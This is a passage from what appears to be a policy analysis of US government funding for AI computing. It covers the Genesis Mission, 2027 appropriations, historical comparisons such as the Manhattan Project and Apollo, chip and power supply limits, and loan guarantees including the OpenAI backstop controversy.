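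### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Energy Department leads the mission, which is meant to combine federal supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one research platform. An executive order can assign work to agencies but cannot appropriate money, and the mission had no defined budget when it began.

In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion of commitments to its Genesis AI mission from over 15 agencies (Smith, 2026, *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission*). According to Kovac, the money will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, and will fund research awards, datasets and facilities. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee at the time that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. Because agencies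 are using parts of their own budgets for AI, other research will probably lose money.

The Energy Department announced its first Genesis projects on the same day. It selected 278 projects involving 342 institutions, according to *US DOE Unveils 278 AI-Driven Science Projects Under Genesis Mission* (2026). The projects came from the department's own call for applications, according to its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026), and are not a breakdown of the $5 billion. The awards fund research, such as a $60 million effort to use AI in designing and building nuclear plants. The teams will use computers, but the awards do not pay for a new national cluster.

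In October, the department awarded $159 million for a second phase of Genesis projects and $96 million to early-career researchers (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*).

#### Donated computing

Companies pledged $2.4 billion of AI tools and computing credits that month, part of more than $6 billion in science initiatives (Edwards, *White House Announces Over $6B in Science Initiatives*, 2026). Nvidia promised $1 billion, the chip designer AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each (凤凰网, *英伟达、AMD、OpenAI等巨头承诺24亿美元，特朗普政府借AI推动联邦科研*, 2026). These pledges total $2 billion, so other companies presumably promised the remaining $400 million.

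Nvidia will spread its $1 billion contribution over five years, an average of $200 million a year (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years*). Google's share is about what Alphabet spent on capital projects every six or seven hours in the third quarter of 2026.

Credits help scientists, but they do not give the government any computers. Their stated value depends on the prices companies choose, which may be well above the companies' own costs. Cloud capacity is scarce, so scientists with credits may have to wait if paying customers want the same chips. The Chinese news site iFeng (凤凰网) noted that nobody had explained how the companies would reserve capacity for researchers.

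#### The request for new money

For 2027 the White House asked for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would run the mission. The administration wanted to transfer the money from unspent funds under the 2021 infrastructure law, so it was not entirely new. The House Appropriations Committee left the transfer out of its bill, and its report did not mention the office. The same bill would move $2.7 billion of infrastructure money to small nuclear reactors, so the committee does not object in general to reusing that money.

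Lawmakers' doubts seem to be partly about the lack of detail. The American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026) reported that the House committee supports the Genesis Mission but wants to know more about its costs and the infrastructure it needs. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the Senate committee's draft would give Genesis work up to about $467.8 million across three Energy Department offices. If the department spent all of that on a campus at $41 billion per GW, it would get about 11 MW, slightly less than the power of the Summit supercomputer in 2019.

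Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told Wilkinson in November that its impact was "limited by funding" and that it could not reach full scale unless Congress made it "their own". By then, around 70 organisations had joined the mission's consortium and industry pledges had grown to $2.5 billion.

The department also has a regular budget for scientific computing, which pays for supercomputers, networks and computing research. The Congressional Research Service puts that programme's 2026 funding at about $1.12 billion. The White House asked for slightly less for 2027, and the House committee's bill would provide $1.175 billion.

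| Sum | Source of the money | Status in early December 2026 | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $5 billion | Budgets of more than 15 agencies | Agencies have committed it | Research awards, data and facilities |
| $2.4 billion | Companies | Companies have pledged it | Tools and computing credits |
| $1.2 billion | Unspent infrastructure money | Both chambers have rejected the request | AI and quantum office |
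| Up to $467.8 million | 2027 appropriation | Senate committee draft | Genesis work in three offices |
| $1.175 billion | 2027 appropriation | House committee bill | Supercomputers, networks and computing research |

Only the last two rows of the table would be ordinary new appropriations, and they may overlap because the supercomputing programme supports Genesis. Adding up the rows would therefore not give a meaningful total. Much less than the headline $5 billion will probably go towards buying computers for the government, but agencies have not published a breakdown.

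### The 2027 budget in Congress

Congress writes 12 appropriations bills for each fiscal year. The Senate committee finished releasing its drafts on 16 November, six weeks after the year began, according to the National Association of Counties' *Senate Appropriations Committee releases all twelve appropriations bills* (2026). Until Congress agrees on final versions, agencies operate under a continuing resolution, a temporary law that generally keeps funding at the previous year's level.

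The current continuing resolution expires on 11 December. Such laws extend funding for existing activities. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026), a draft from August, would fund those "conducted in fiscal year 2026", for example. Under such a law, an agency can keep an existing supercomputer running but generally cannot start a new one. Congress can add exceptions, known as anomalies, for urgent needs.

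Another temporary funding law is the most likely outcome. Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that the White House had suggested an extension to 31 March, while some Democrats preferred February. The March date would keep the Energy Department on 2026 funding for half of the 2027 fiscal year.

Even the extension is uncertain. On 3 December, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step towards combining it with the annual defence policy bill and other measures (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). Lawmakers were also negotiating limits on military action against Iran. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, said "no way" to the combined package (Rosenberg, 2026, *Quote of the Day*). If the talks failed, the government would have its third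 funding lapse of the year. Democrats will take control of the House in January and may want different final bills.

None of these disputes is about AI, but they would still delay an AI project. The Energy Department may have to wait for an agreement about Iran, whereas Alphabet can raise its spending plans from one quarter to the next.

### The National AI Research Resource

The NSF's National AI Research Resource gives researchers and students access to computing, data and AI models that they could not afford. Congress ordered a plan for it in a 2020 law, and the planning task force estimated in 2023 that the resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The NSF began a pilot in January 2024 with contributions from companies and other agencies.

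The programme is becoming more permanent, though it remains small. In September 2026 the NSF announced an operations center. *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) describes the center as a way to widen access to computing. The University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run it jointly, according to *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison, 2026).

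A month earlier, the NSF had launched a related $100 million programme of regional computing hubs, starting with ten (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). The NSF wants the hubs to be partnerships that include state and local governments. If the first ten shared all the money equally, each would get $10 million. At the price of Meta's Aiken site, that would pay for the equivalent of about 300 H100s, enough for many university projects but not for training a leading model.

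The commerce, justice and science bill funds the NSF. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.1 billion of discretionary budget authority for the whole bill, which also covers NASA and the Justice Department. Congress has not passed the bill, so the NSF is also operating under the temporary law.

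An appropriation would not guarantee that the money reached researchers on time. At the July hearing, lawmakers asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion of delayed NSF grants and about large differences between planned and actual spending in 2026. Kratsios said he did not know the details, according to Kovac.

### Public computing programmes abroad

The European Union plans to share the cost of its largest sites with companies. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a fund that aimed to raise €20 billion for AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. The Commission later proposed limiting the EU's own contribution to 17% of a site's capital cost and expected participating countries to provide at least as much, which would leave companies to pay up to two-thirds. At the start of 2026 the EU had not yet chosen any sites.

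The British government pays nearly the full cost of the country's public research computers. It spent £225 million on Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. It also promised up to £2 billion for public computing and aims to expand its AI research capacity twentyfold by 2030. Even the full £2 billion would buy only a small part of a leading American AI data center campus.

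China's public share is probably the largest of the three and is the hardest to measure. In mid-2025, Bank of America forecast that Chinese capital spending on AI would reach up to 700 billion yuan (about $98 billion) that year, with the government providing up to 400 billion, or 57%. The best-known state fund, which raised 344 billion yuan in 2024, invests mainly in chipmaking rather than data centers.

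China has a national plan to build data centers in the country's west, where power is cheaper. Officials reported that direct investment in the plan's computing hubs had passed 43.5 billion yuan by mid-2024, and that the total with related investment was over 200 billion. Neither figure separates government money from company money. State-owned telephone companies are among the main builders, and they can borrow from state-owned banks without waiting for a legislature to pass an annual budget.

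## Whether a government project could match private spending

The United States could afford to own the largest AI campus in the world. With a budget like Apollo's, it could spend nearly as much as one of the biggest cloud companies did in 2026. Matching the whole industry would take more than $800 billion a year. The Manhattan Project's peak share of the economy would be about a sixth of that today. More money would not quickly increase the supply of chips or power equipment, so in its first years a government project would mostly take capacity that companies had planned to buy.

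### What "match" could mean

A government could try to match the industry's yearly spending, the spending of the largest company, or the cost of the largest cluster. The most expensive of these options would cost about twenty times as much as the least expensive.

| What the government matches | Private benchmark | Cost | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The industry's yearly spending | Five hyperscalers in 2026 | Over $800 billion a year | 2.5% |
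| One of the largest companies | Alphabet in 2026 | About $200 billion a year | 0.6% |
| The largest single cluster | Microsoft's Fairwater campus in 2028 | About $37 billion a year for three years | 0.1% |

These shares assume a GDP of about $32.3 trillion, calculated from the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *U.S. Ran a $2 Trillion Deficit Last Year, We Estimate* (2026), which puts federal spending at $7.4 trillion, or 22.9% of GDP. The Fairwater row uses Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of $41 billion per GW for the 2.7 GW campus.

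The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, counts about $670 billion of spending on compute clusters by the biggest American technology companies this year, roughly 2% of GDP. This total slightly overstates spending on AI because it includes some unrelated spending.

All three benchmarks are also rising. Alphabet expects to spend more than $300 billion in 2027, and on the trend Pilz and colleagues found, the leading campus of mid-2030 would cost about $290 billion. Spread over three years, that cost would still be only 0.3% of GDP a year.

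The right benchmark depends on the government's goal. Training one advanced model at a secure site takes a single large cluster. Keeping up with a leading developer takes considerably more, because researchers need computing for experiments and users need it to run the finished models. Matching the whole industry's spending makes sense only if the government wants to supply a large part of the country's computing itself.

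### Manhattan and Apollo at today's scale

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946 ($22 billion in 2008 dollars), and Apollo cost $19.4 billion between 1960 and 1973 ($98 billion in 2008 dollars), according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. Prices have risen by roughly half since 2008, so the Manhattan Project cost less in today's money than Alphabet spent on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026.

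Shares of the economy or of the federal budget are a fairer comparison, because both were much smaller then.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Peak share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| The same share of GDP today | $129 billion | $129 billion |
| Peak share of federal spending | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| The same share of federal spending today | $74 billion | $163 billion |

Even $74 billion a year would pay for a campus like Fairwater in about 18 months. A programme with Apollo's share of federal spending would have a budget four-fifths the size of Alphabet's planned spending for 2026. Neither programme is a precedent for a government matching the industry's spending.

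Peak-year figures also overstate what both projects spent in most years. In 2008 dollars, the Manhattan Project averaged $4 billion a year over five years, and Apollo averaged $7 billion a year over 14 years.

### Room in the federal budget

The federal government spent $7.4 trillion in fiscal year 2026 and collected $5.4 trillion, leaving a deficit of $1.99 trillion. Net interest on its debt cost $1.05 trillion, more than it spent on defense, according to Treasury data reported in *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day and jumped 8%* (Ma, 2026).

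The equivalent of the Manhattan Project's peak year would cost $129 billion, about as much as six weeks of federal interest payments and at least 12% of the defense budget. Matching the industry's spending would cost $800 billion a year, three-quarters of the annual interest bill. If Congress borrowed all of it, the deficit would rise by 40%.

The trillions that Congress appropriated in 2020, which Aschenbrenner cites as a precedent, show that the government can raise such sums. But the government could borrow very cheaply that year, whereas by October 2026 the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds had passed 5%. At that rate, each $800 billion borrowed adds $40 billion a year in interest until the government repays it.

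Heavy borrowing could also make existing debt more expensive to refinance. More than $10 trillion of federal debt falls due within a year, according to Ma, and the Treasury has to replace most of it with new loans. If a large AI programme raised interest rates by a tenth of a percentage point, refinancing that $10 trillion would cost an extra $10 billion a year.

Federal interest costs were already growing without an AI project. In February, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares forecasts for Congress, projected that annual interest would reach $2.1 trillion by 2036, assuming Treasury yields of no more than 4.4%. If yields stayed about a percentage point above the CBO's forecast, annual interest would reach $2.8 trillion, according to a Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget estimate that Ma cites. The committee campaigns for lower deficits, but few budget experts would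 dispute the arithmetic behind its warning.

A government that can run a $2 trillion deficit could fund one cluster at $37 billion a year. It could probably spend $200 billion a year too, if enough lawmakers thought the project was as urgent as a war. Spending $800 billion a year would add nearly the equivalent of another defense budget, and Congress would almost certainly have to raise taxes or cut major programmes to sustain it.

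### Railroads, highways and fiber

Van Nieuwerburgh projects that American AI investment would average 3.63% of GDP a year, more than any earlier infrastructure boom he compares it with. The railroad and telecom figures below appear in EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026), and the others in 许's transcript of Van Nieuwerburgh's Brookings interview.

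| Boom | Average yearly share of GDP | Same share today | Who mostly paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, 2025–2032 (projected) | 3.63% | $1.17 trillion | Companies and their lenders |
| Railroads, 1870–1890 | 2.24% | $720 billion | Private investors |
| Highways, 1950s | 1.1% | $355 billion | Federal and state governments |
| Telecoms and fiber, 1996–2003 | 1.10% | $355 billion | Companies and their lenders |
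| Canals | 0.66% | $210 billion | States and private companies |
| Electrification | 0.5% | $160 billion | Mostly private utilities |

The historical figures are rough. Van Nieuwerburgh told Brookings that their methods differ and that the railroad figure leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. Railroad investment passed 4% of GDP in some years. His March draft put electrification at 1.1%, more than twice the later figure, and telecoms at only 0.8%.

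He calculates that the AI share would fall to about 3% if real GDP grew by 4% a year. That growth rate looks less extreme than it once did. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put annualized growth at 4.3%, up from 2.2% in the second quarter, although one quarter is weak evidence about the next six years.

Highways are a better precedent for a large public AI programme than the Manhattan Project. Governments spent almost three times the project's peak share of GDP on roads, and they sustained that spending for years. A similar share of GDP today would exceed Alphabet's planned spending for both 2026 and 2027.

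However, highways had political advantages that a cluster lacks. Fuel taxes gave the federal programme its own income, and nearly every member of Congress could show voters a new road, whereas a cluster's few campuses would benefit only a few districts. Roads also last far longer than AI chips.

### Epoch AI's estimate of a national project

The most detailed public estimate of what a government project could build comes from Epoch AI. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, concluded that the United States could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4 and about 500 times the largest run at the time of their estimate. They did not recommend a project or predict that one would happen.

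The figure comes from two calculations. One starts with a budget of $244 billion a year for three years, described as matching NASA's peak share of GDP during Apollo, 0.8%. It assumes that 80% of the money buys hardware and that each dollar buys 30% more computing every year. The chips then run for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed, using a low-precision format that doubles their output. The result is 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

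In the other method, Berg and Ho extrapolate Nvidia's revenue, estimate the American share, and assume that one national project can use nearly all the chips. They estimate hardware purchases of about $230 billion a year and the equivalent of about 27 million H100s, which could perform 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days.

Berg and Ho's figure of 0.8% of GDP overstates spending on Apollo because it covers all of NASA, which also did much other work. The Congressional Research Service puts NASA's 1966 funding at $4.5 billion, of which Apollo received $3.0 billion. If Apollo was 0.4% of GDP, all of NASA was about 0.6%, which is still less than Berg and Ho assume. The two sources may be measuring NASA's budget differently.

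#### Updating the prices

Berg and Ho's cost estimate has held up well. NASA's 0.8% share of GDP would be about $258 billion today. Three years of that spending would buy the equivalent of about 31 million H100s, assuming the late-2026 price of Meta's Aiken site ($33,000 per H100-equivalent) and the same 30% yearly improvement. Under their other assumptions, those chips could perform about 2.1 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days, almost exactly their original result.

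Berg and Ho's estimate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 GW looks much too low. Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million and can draw 946 MW, so at the same efficiency 27 million would need about 23 GW before counting cooling. Newer chips will be more efficient, but probably not three times as efficient across a fleet bought over several years.

Most of the gap seems to come from Berg and Ho's apparent assumption that chips running at 40% of their peak speed draw 40% of their peak power. They list 40% utilization among the inputs to their power figure, and the figure can't be reproduced without that assumption. But a chip waiting for data still uses a lot of electricity, and the site needs enough capacity for peak demand. Without the assumption, their method gives about 18.5 GW.

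The 18.5 GW figure matters for the conclusion that power would not hold the project back. That conclusion relied on companies' plans to install 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity in 2027, which is more than the project was estimated to need but less than half of 18.5 GW. Spreading the training run over several campuses would help, since no single place would have to supply all the power.

The project's likely completion date has also moved back. Epoch AI earlier found that existing trends would make a run of about this size feasible by 2030, so a project that finished in 2027 would have been well ahead. A project that Congress first funded in October 2027 and that bought chips for three years would finish in late 2030, with little or no lead. To get ahead, the government would have to pool computers that companies already own. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would bring progress forward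 by about a year, but the government would need control over private machines, which funding alone may not secure.

### Why money does not quickly buy more chips

Berg and Ho left out how a huge new buyer would affect prices. This omission is serious because the government would order from the same few suppliers as everyone else.

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips, including Nvidia's. These chips need high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Specialized factories then join the memory and the processor in one package. A shortage of any part delays the finished product, and a new chip or memory factory usually takes years to build and bring up to full production.

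Power equipment is similar. Three manufacturers, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, dominate the market for large gas turbines. They have been reluctant to expand too fast, partly because a boom that ended in the early 2000s left the industry with too many factories. Van Nieuwerburgh adds that getting grid access and permits can take several years, and that power is now the main constraint in many places.

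The government can shorten some of these waits. In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved reforms meant to cut grid connection times from several years to about 90 days. But a faster connection does not help much if the grid has no spare electricity, and AEI's *AI infrastructure is a new asset class* notes that the commission cannot speed up permits for transmission lines, find sites for new power plants or settle disagreements among states.

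#### Taking chips from private buyers

Suppose that suppliers can equip 20 GW of data centers next year and that companies have already ordered all of that equipment. If the government then tried to buy $250 billion worth, it would have to outbid some of those companies. Suppose that this raises equipment prices by 20% before enough companies drop out.

A gigawatt would then cost about $47 billion, including $34 billion for equipment. The government would get 5.4 GW, and companies would get the other 14.6 GW and pay about $82 billion more for it than they had planned. The country would still add 20 GW of capacity. Suppliers would collect higher prices, and the main change would be who owned the computers.

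If a government project only takes chips that companies would have bought, its value depends on the goal. Moving chips from Microsoft to the Energy Department does not by itself help the United States have more computing than China, but it may be exactly what someone wants if they think the state should control the most powerful models. Displacement also makes it cheaper for the government to match the industry. With a fixed supply, each gigawatt the government buys is one fewer for companies, so it needs only half of the total.

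Over a longer period, a public order could increase the supply of chips and turbines. Manufacturers worry about building factories that will stand empty after the boom, and a firm ten-year order would reduce that risk. Yearly appropriations are poorly suited to backing such an order, because a supplier that expects Congress to cut the funding in 2029 will not build a factory that opens in 2030.

Unfinished private projects may also leave room for a government one. EconoTimes reports that in Van Nieuwerburgh's model, developers complete 182.8 GW of planned capacity by 2032 and never finish another 226.9 GW. A government could take over some of the abandoned sites without displacing private developers. However, private buyers would probably take the best sites first, and many of the others would presumably have failed for lack of power.

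Public and private projects would compete for construction workers as well as computing equipment. Fortune (2025) reported a concern that data center construction could reduce homebuilding where both need the same workers. A public project would add to that problem wherever private developers were already building.

### Yearly votes and nervous markets

Private builders are generally faster. Berg and Ho report that xAI built the original Colossus in just over four months, and say that 16 months would usually be very impressive for a similar project. Under the normal schedule, a federal agency would need more than 16 months just to prepare a budget request and get it through Congress.

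Congress can move much faster in an emergency. In February 1944, its leaders gave the War Department essentially a "blank check" for the Manhattan Project, according to the Congressional Research Service. They knew almost nothing about the project, and officials discouraged members of Congress from asking questions. The original estimate was about $148 million through 1944, but the final cost through 1946 was nearly 15 times that.

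It is hard to imagine Congress funding AI clusters in secret, as it did the atomic bomb. Commercial satellites photograph every large campus, and a $100 billion line in the budget would attract attention even if its purpose were secret. Lawmakers in 1944 were already funding a world war, in which the bomb was a small expense. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn "somber" around 2026 or 2027 and officials to start asking whether they needed an AGI project. Officials are more worried than they were in 2024, but Congress has not yet passed a 2027 budget for the much smaller Genesis Mission.

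A government project would have to sustain its spending as well as start quickly, because a cluster continually needs new equipment. Funding for the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program rose rapidly and then fell rapidly. The cuts did little harm to their main goals, because bomb designs still worked years later and the first moon landing did not need repeating. But a cluster that lost its funding after five years would soon fall behind.

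Private funding can also disappear. In *The AI spending boom terrifies me*, the financial historian Ahamed (2026) compares AI with the American railroads of the early 1870s, when private investors put 2–3% of GDP into railroads. In September 1873 the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed after it could not sell enough railroad bonds, and the panic that followed stopped much of the construction.

The large technology companies are more exposed to such a panic than they were a few years ago. In the third quarter of 2025, they spent more on capital projects than their operations brought in for the first time, according to *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the New York Federal Reserve's research blog, Liberty Street Economics. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons AI computing might depart from its trend, along with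 regulation and shortages of chips or energy.

If lenders stopped financing AI clusters, the companies would still have their own cash, whereas railroads in 1873 had nothing comparable to Alphabet's search business. Alphabet's operations brought in $42 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $168 billion a year at that pace. Without any new borrowing, it could spend more in a year than a government project would receive at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP.

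A crash in AI investment would be the easiest time for a government to catch up with private spending. Suppliers would have unsold chips, developers would have half-empty data centers, and the Treasury can often borrow more cheaply when investors are frightened. But Congress would have to fund the purchases just as voters were reading that AI had been a bubble. That is possible, though it would take unusual determination.

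### Spending without a return

A company buys a cluster because it hopes to earn more than the cluster costs. On Epoch AI's standard estimate, it would have to earn at least $8.5 billion a year for each gigawatt of computing equipment. A government can build a cluster that earns nothing, so it could reserve the machines for research with no obvious customer or keep them running through a recession.

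A government can fund AI clusters without needing a financial return. This is an advantage for work that markets neglect, but it does less to help a government match private spending. Investors have been willing to pay for data centers years before the expected revenue arrives, so the need for a return is not limiting companies much at present. If it begins to, private spending will fall and become easier to match.

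Revenue also lets companies keep buying clusters, since the owner of a cluster that makes money can put that money toward the next one and has a reason to do so. Congress would have to appropriate the full price of each new cluster if the government's clusters produced only scientific papers or military secrets. The government could rent out spare capacity, but it would then need customers, prices and sales staff, and would lose some of its freedom to ignore the market.

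Congress funded energy research heavily after the oil shocks of the 1970s. The Congressional Research Service notes that new energy technologies had to compete in a market, whereas the government itself was the customer for the atomic bomb and the Apollo spacecraft. One federal energy effort, the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, ended in 1986 after energy prices fell and it lost political support.

Which precedent fits a government AI project depends on its purpose. An intelligence agency that wants a secure model for its own analysts is in the same position as NASA in 1961. A programme to give the whole country cheap AI is closer to the synthetic fuels programme, because a better private product could make it pointless within a year.

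The bomb and moon projects also had clear end points, such as landing a person on the moon. Training a model of a certain size on a secure site could be a similar goal. Matching private spending has no end point, and the amount required depends on what Alphabet and its competitors decide to spend each quarter.

### What $250 billion a year would buy

An appropriation of $250 billion a year would be about 0.8% of GDP, close to NASA's peak share by Berg and Ho's figure. It would also be about 3.4% of federal spending and equal to at least 24% of the defense budget. If Congress borrowed it all, the deficit would rise from 6.2% of GDP to about 6.9%, and at a 5% interest rate, each year's appropriation would add $12.5 billion to annual interest costs.

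The Treasury could raise the money without much trouble. *After a summer of reorganizing public debt* (Pringle, 2026) reports that it borrowed more than $100 billion a week in October 2026, so $250 billion is less than three weeks of borrowing at that pace. October was an unusually heavy month, though, with a deficit of $409 billion, compared with a monthly average of about $166 billion in the previous fiscal year.

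At $41 billion per GW, the money would buy 6.1 GW of finished campuses a year. It would buy 8.3 GW at Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion per GW, but only 3.1 GW at the top of Jensen Huang's range.

Van Nieuwerburgh expects developers to complete 183 GW in the United States over eight years, or about 23 GW a year, so 6.1 GW would be 27% of that annual average. It would also be 17% of the 36 GW under construction in March 2026, according to his earlier draft. An order of that size would affect prices, and in the first few years most of the 6.1 GW would probably displace planned private capacity.

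Whether $250 billion a year would match private spending depends on the benchmark. It would pay for two campuses the size of Fairwater every year, with money left over. It would exceed Alphabet's 2026 spending but fall short of the company's plans for 2027, when a new appropriation could not yet buy much. It would be less than a third of what the five hyperscalers are spending in 2026.

#### The cost of keeping it running

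The cost of replacing equipment would soon dominate the budget. The figures below assume that equipment lasts five years, prices stay the same and the government replaces everything on time.

| Years of the programme | Replacement equipment per year | New capacity per year | Total capacity at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | None | 6.1 GW | 30 GW |
| 6–10 | $171 billion | 1.9 GW | 40 GW |
| 11–15 | $225 billion | 0.6 GW | 43 GW |

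From the sixth year, the government would spend more than two-thirds of the appropriation on replacing old equipment, and the fleet would grow less than a third as fast as before. The fleet could never grow much beyond 45 GW, because replacement alone would then use the full $250 billion. If the equipment lasted only three years, the limit would be about 27 GW. The table leaves out electricity, which would add around $15 billion a year by the end of the fifth year.

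The fleet would still do more work each year, since new chips are better than the ones they replace. But companies would make the same upgrades, and those with growing revenue could also expand their fleets. After spending more than $1 trillion, the government would still need Congress to raise the appropriation every few years to keep its share of the country's computing.

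## Private construction with public support

A government that does not want to buy its own clusters can help companies build theirs by guaranteeing their debts, taxing them less, buying shares in them, promising to rent their computers, or providing land and power. The United States already gives far more help through tax breaks and loans than it spends on its own computers. Most of this support costs the budget little at first, but a guarantee could later cost ten times what the government set aside for it.

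### Five instruments

Under a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay lenders if the borrower cannot. Tax relief lets a company pay less tax, or pay it later, when it invests. An equity stake makes the government a part-owner, with a share of any gains and losses. Under a long-term purchase commitment, an agency agrees to buy computing for several years, and the builder borrows against the promised payments. The government can also lease federal land to a developer or help to finance its power supply.

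| Instrument | Cost to the budget at the start | Possible later cost | Private money it draws in | Conditions the government can attach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan guarantee | Expected loss, minus fees | Up to the whole guaranteed debt | Most of the construction debt | Fees, a minimum investment by owners, a claim on the assets |
| Tax relief | Lost revenue, with no yearly vote | Grows with investment, often without a limit | The rest of the cost, though companies may have planned to spend it anyway | Mostly rules about what qualifies |
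| Equity stake | Purchase price, or nothing if donated | Loss of the price paid | Whatever other investors add | Whatever the share agreement contains |
| Purchase commitment | Full price, or the first year plus a cancellation reserve | Paying for computing nobody needs | Loans secured on the contract | Detailed terms on security, price and delivery |
| Federal land or power | Little for land, expected loss for power loans | Clean-up costs, or unpaid loans | Nearly the whole cost of the campus | Lease and loan terms |

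### What a $100 billion guarantee costs

Under the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, an agency that guarantees a loan records the guarantee's expected lifetime cost to the government when it makes the commitment. This cost is calculated at present value, after subtracting any fees. Congress has to provide only that amount, so a guarantee is much easier to fund than a purchase of the same size.

Suppose the Energy Department guarantees $100 billion of one company's debt. The department puts the chance of failure at 10% and expects to recover half the money by selling the campuses, so the expected loss is 5%. Leaving aside the timing of payments, the budget records $5 billion as the cost of the guarantee.

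If the company fails, the government pays the lenders $100 billion, recovers $50 billion and loses the rest. The $45 billion of that loss that nobody set aside is almost as much as the department's whole 2026 appropriation, but the 1990 law provides it automatically, without a new vote. If the company failed because demand for AI had collapsed, the campuses might sell for only $20 billion, and the loss would be $80 billion.

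An expected loss is a better guide when the government makes or guarantees many unrelated loans. If it guaranteed 20 loans of $5 billion each, about two would default, at a cost of $2.5 billion apiece. Most federal credit is of this kind, since mortgage guarantees and student loans make up 87% of the $1.9 trillion of new credit expected in 2027, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027*. Loans to AI campuses would be more likely to default at the same time.

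The budget rules also leave out what investors charge for bearing losses that tend to come in bad times. The Congressional Budget Office also publishes a fair-value estimate, which includes this charge. The credit issued in 2027 would save the government $15.3 billion under the ordinary rules but cost it $51.9 billion at fair value. The gap averages 3.5% of the credit issued, and it reaches 20.8% for one programme that backs investments in small businesses. With a 5% expected loss, the $100 billion guarantee would cost $8.5 billion at fair value using the average gap and about $26 billion using the higher one.

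Bond prices suggest a figure in the middle of that range. Oracle agreed to pay at least 7% on the notes it sold in November 2026, when the Treasury was paying about 5%. If a guarantee cut a borrower's interest rate by two points, it would save $2 billion a year on $100 billion of debt. Ten years of those savings would be worth roughly $15 billion today. A company that paid a $5 billion fee for that guarantee would get a subsidy of around $10 billion, and the budget would show no cost.

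### OpenAI and the federal backstop

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal event on 5 November 2025 that a federal guarantee could "drop the cost of the financing but also increase the loan-to-value", according to KTVZ, an Oregon television station.

A government guarantee could greatly increase loan-to-value, the share of a project's cost that lenders will finance. If lenders cover 70% of the cost, the owners can build a $33 billion campus with $10 billion of their own money. If a guarantee persuades lenders to cover 90%, the same $10 billion is enough for a $100 billion campus. The owners also stand to lose a much smaller share of the project's cost if it fails.

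Friar quickly withdrew the remark. The next day Sam Altman wrote, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers" (Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn't Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI" (Tom's Hardware). On 7 November, unnamed officials repeated that a backstop was not under consideration (Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

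In an interview released the same week, however, Altman had said he expected the government to end up as AI's "insurer of last resort" (Common Dreams). Someone can expect that and still oppose formal guarantees. But if lenders expect it too, they may already be charging AI companies too little interest, and the government collects no fee because it hasn't formally promised a rescue.

In a letter to the White House on 27 October, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), had also proposed extending a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, server production and grid equipment. The credit is worth 35% of qualifying spending, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). If half of the hyperscalers' 2026 spending had qualified, the credit would have cost $140 billion, more than the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would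 equal today. The Treasury would have lost that revenue even if every data center succeeded.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, asked the White House on 18 November what help it planned to give AI companies. In her letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), she wrote that OpenAI wanted grants or loan guarantees that could prop up its data centers. Her claim goes further than the text she cites, in which Lehane asked for grants, loans and guarantees for manufacturers of products such as transformers, copper and chip materials. That support would help OpenAI only indirectly. Warren described the tax credit request accurately.

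### Loans for power, and federal land

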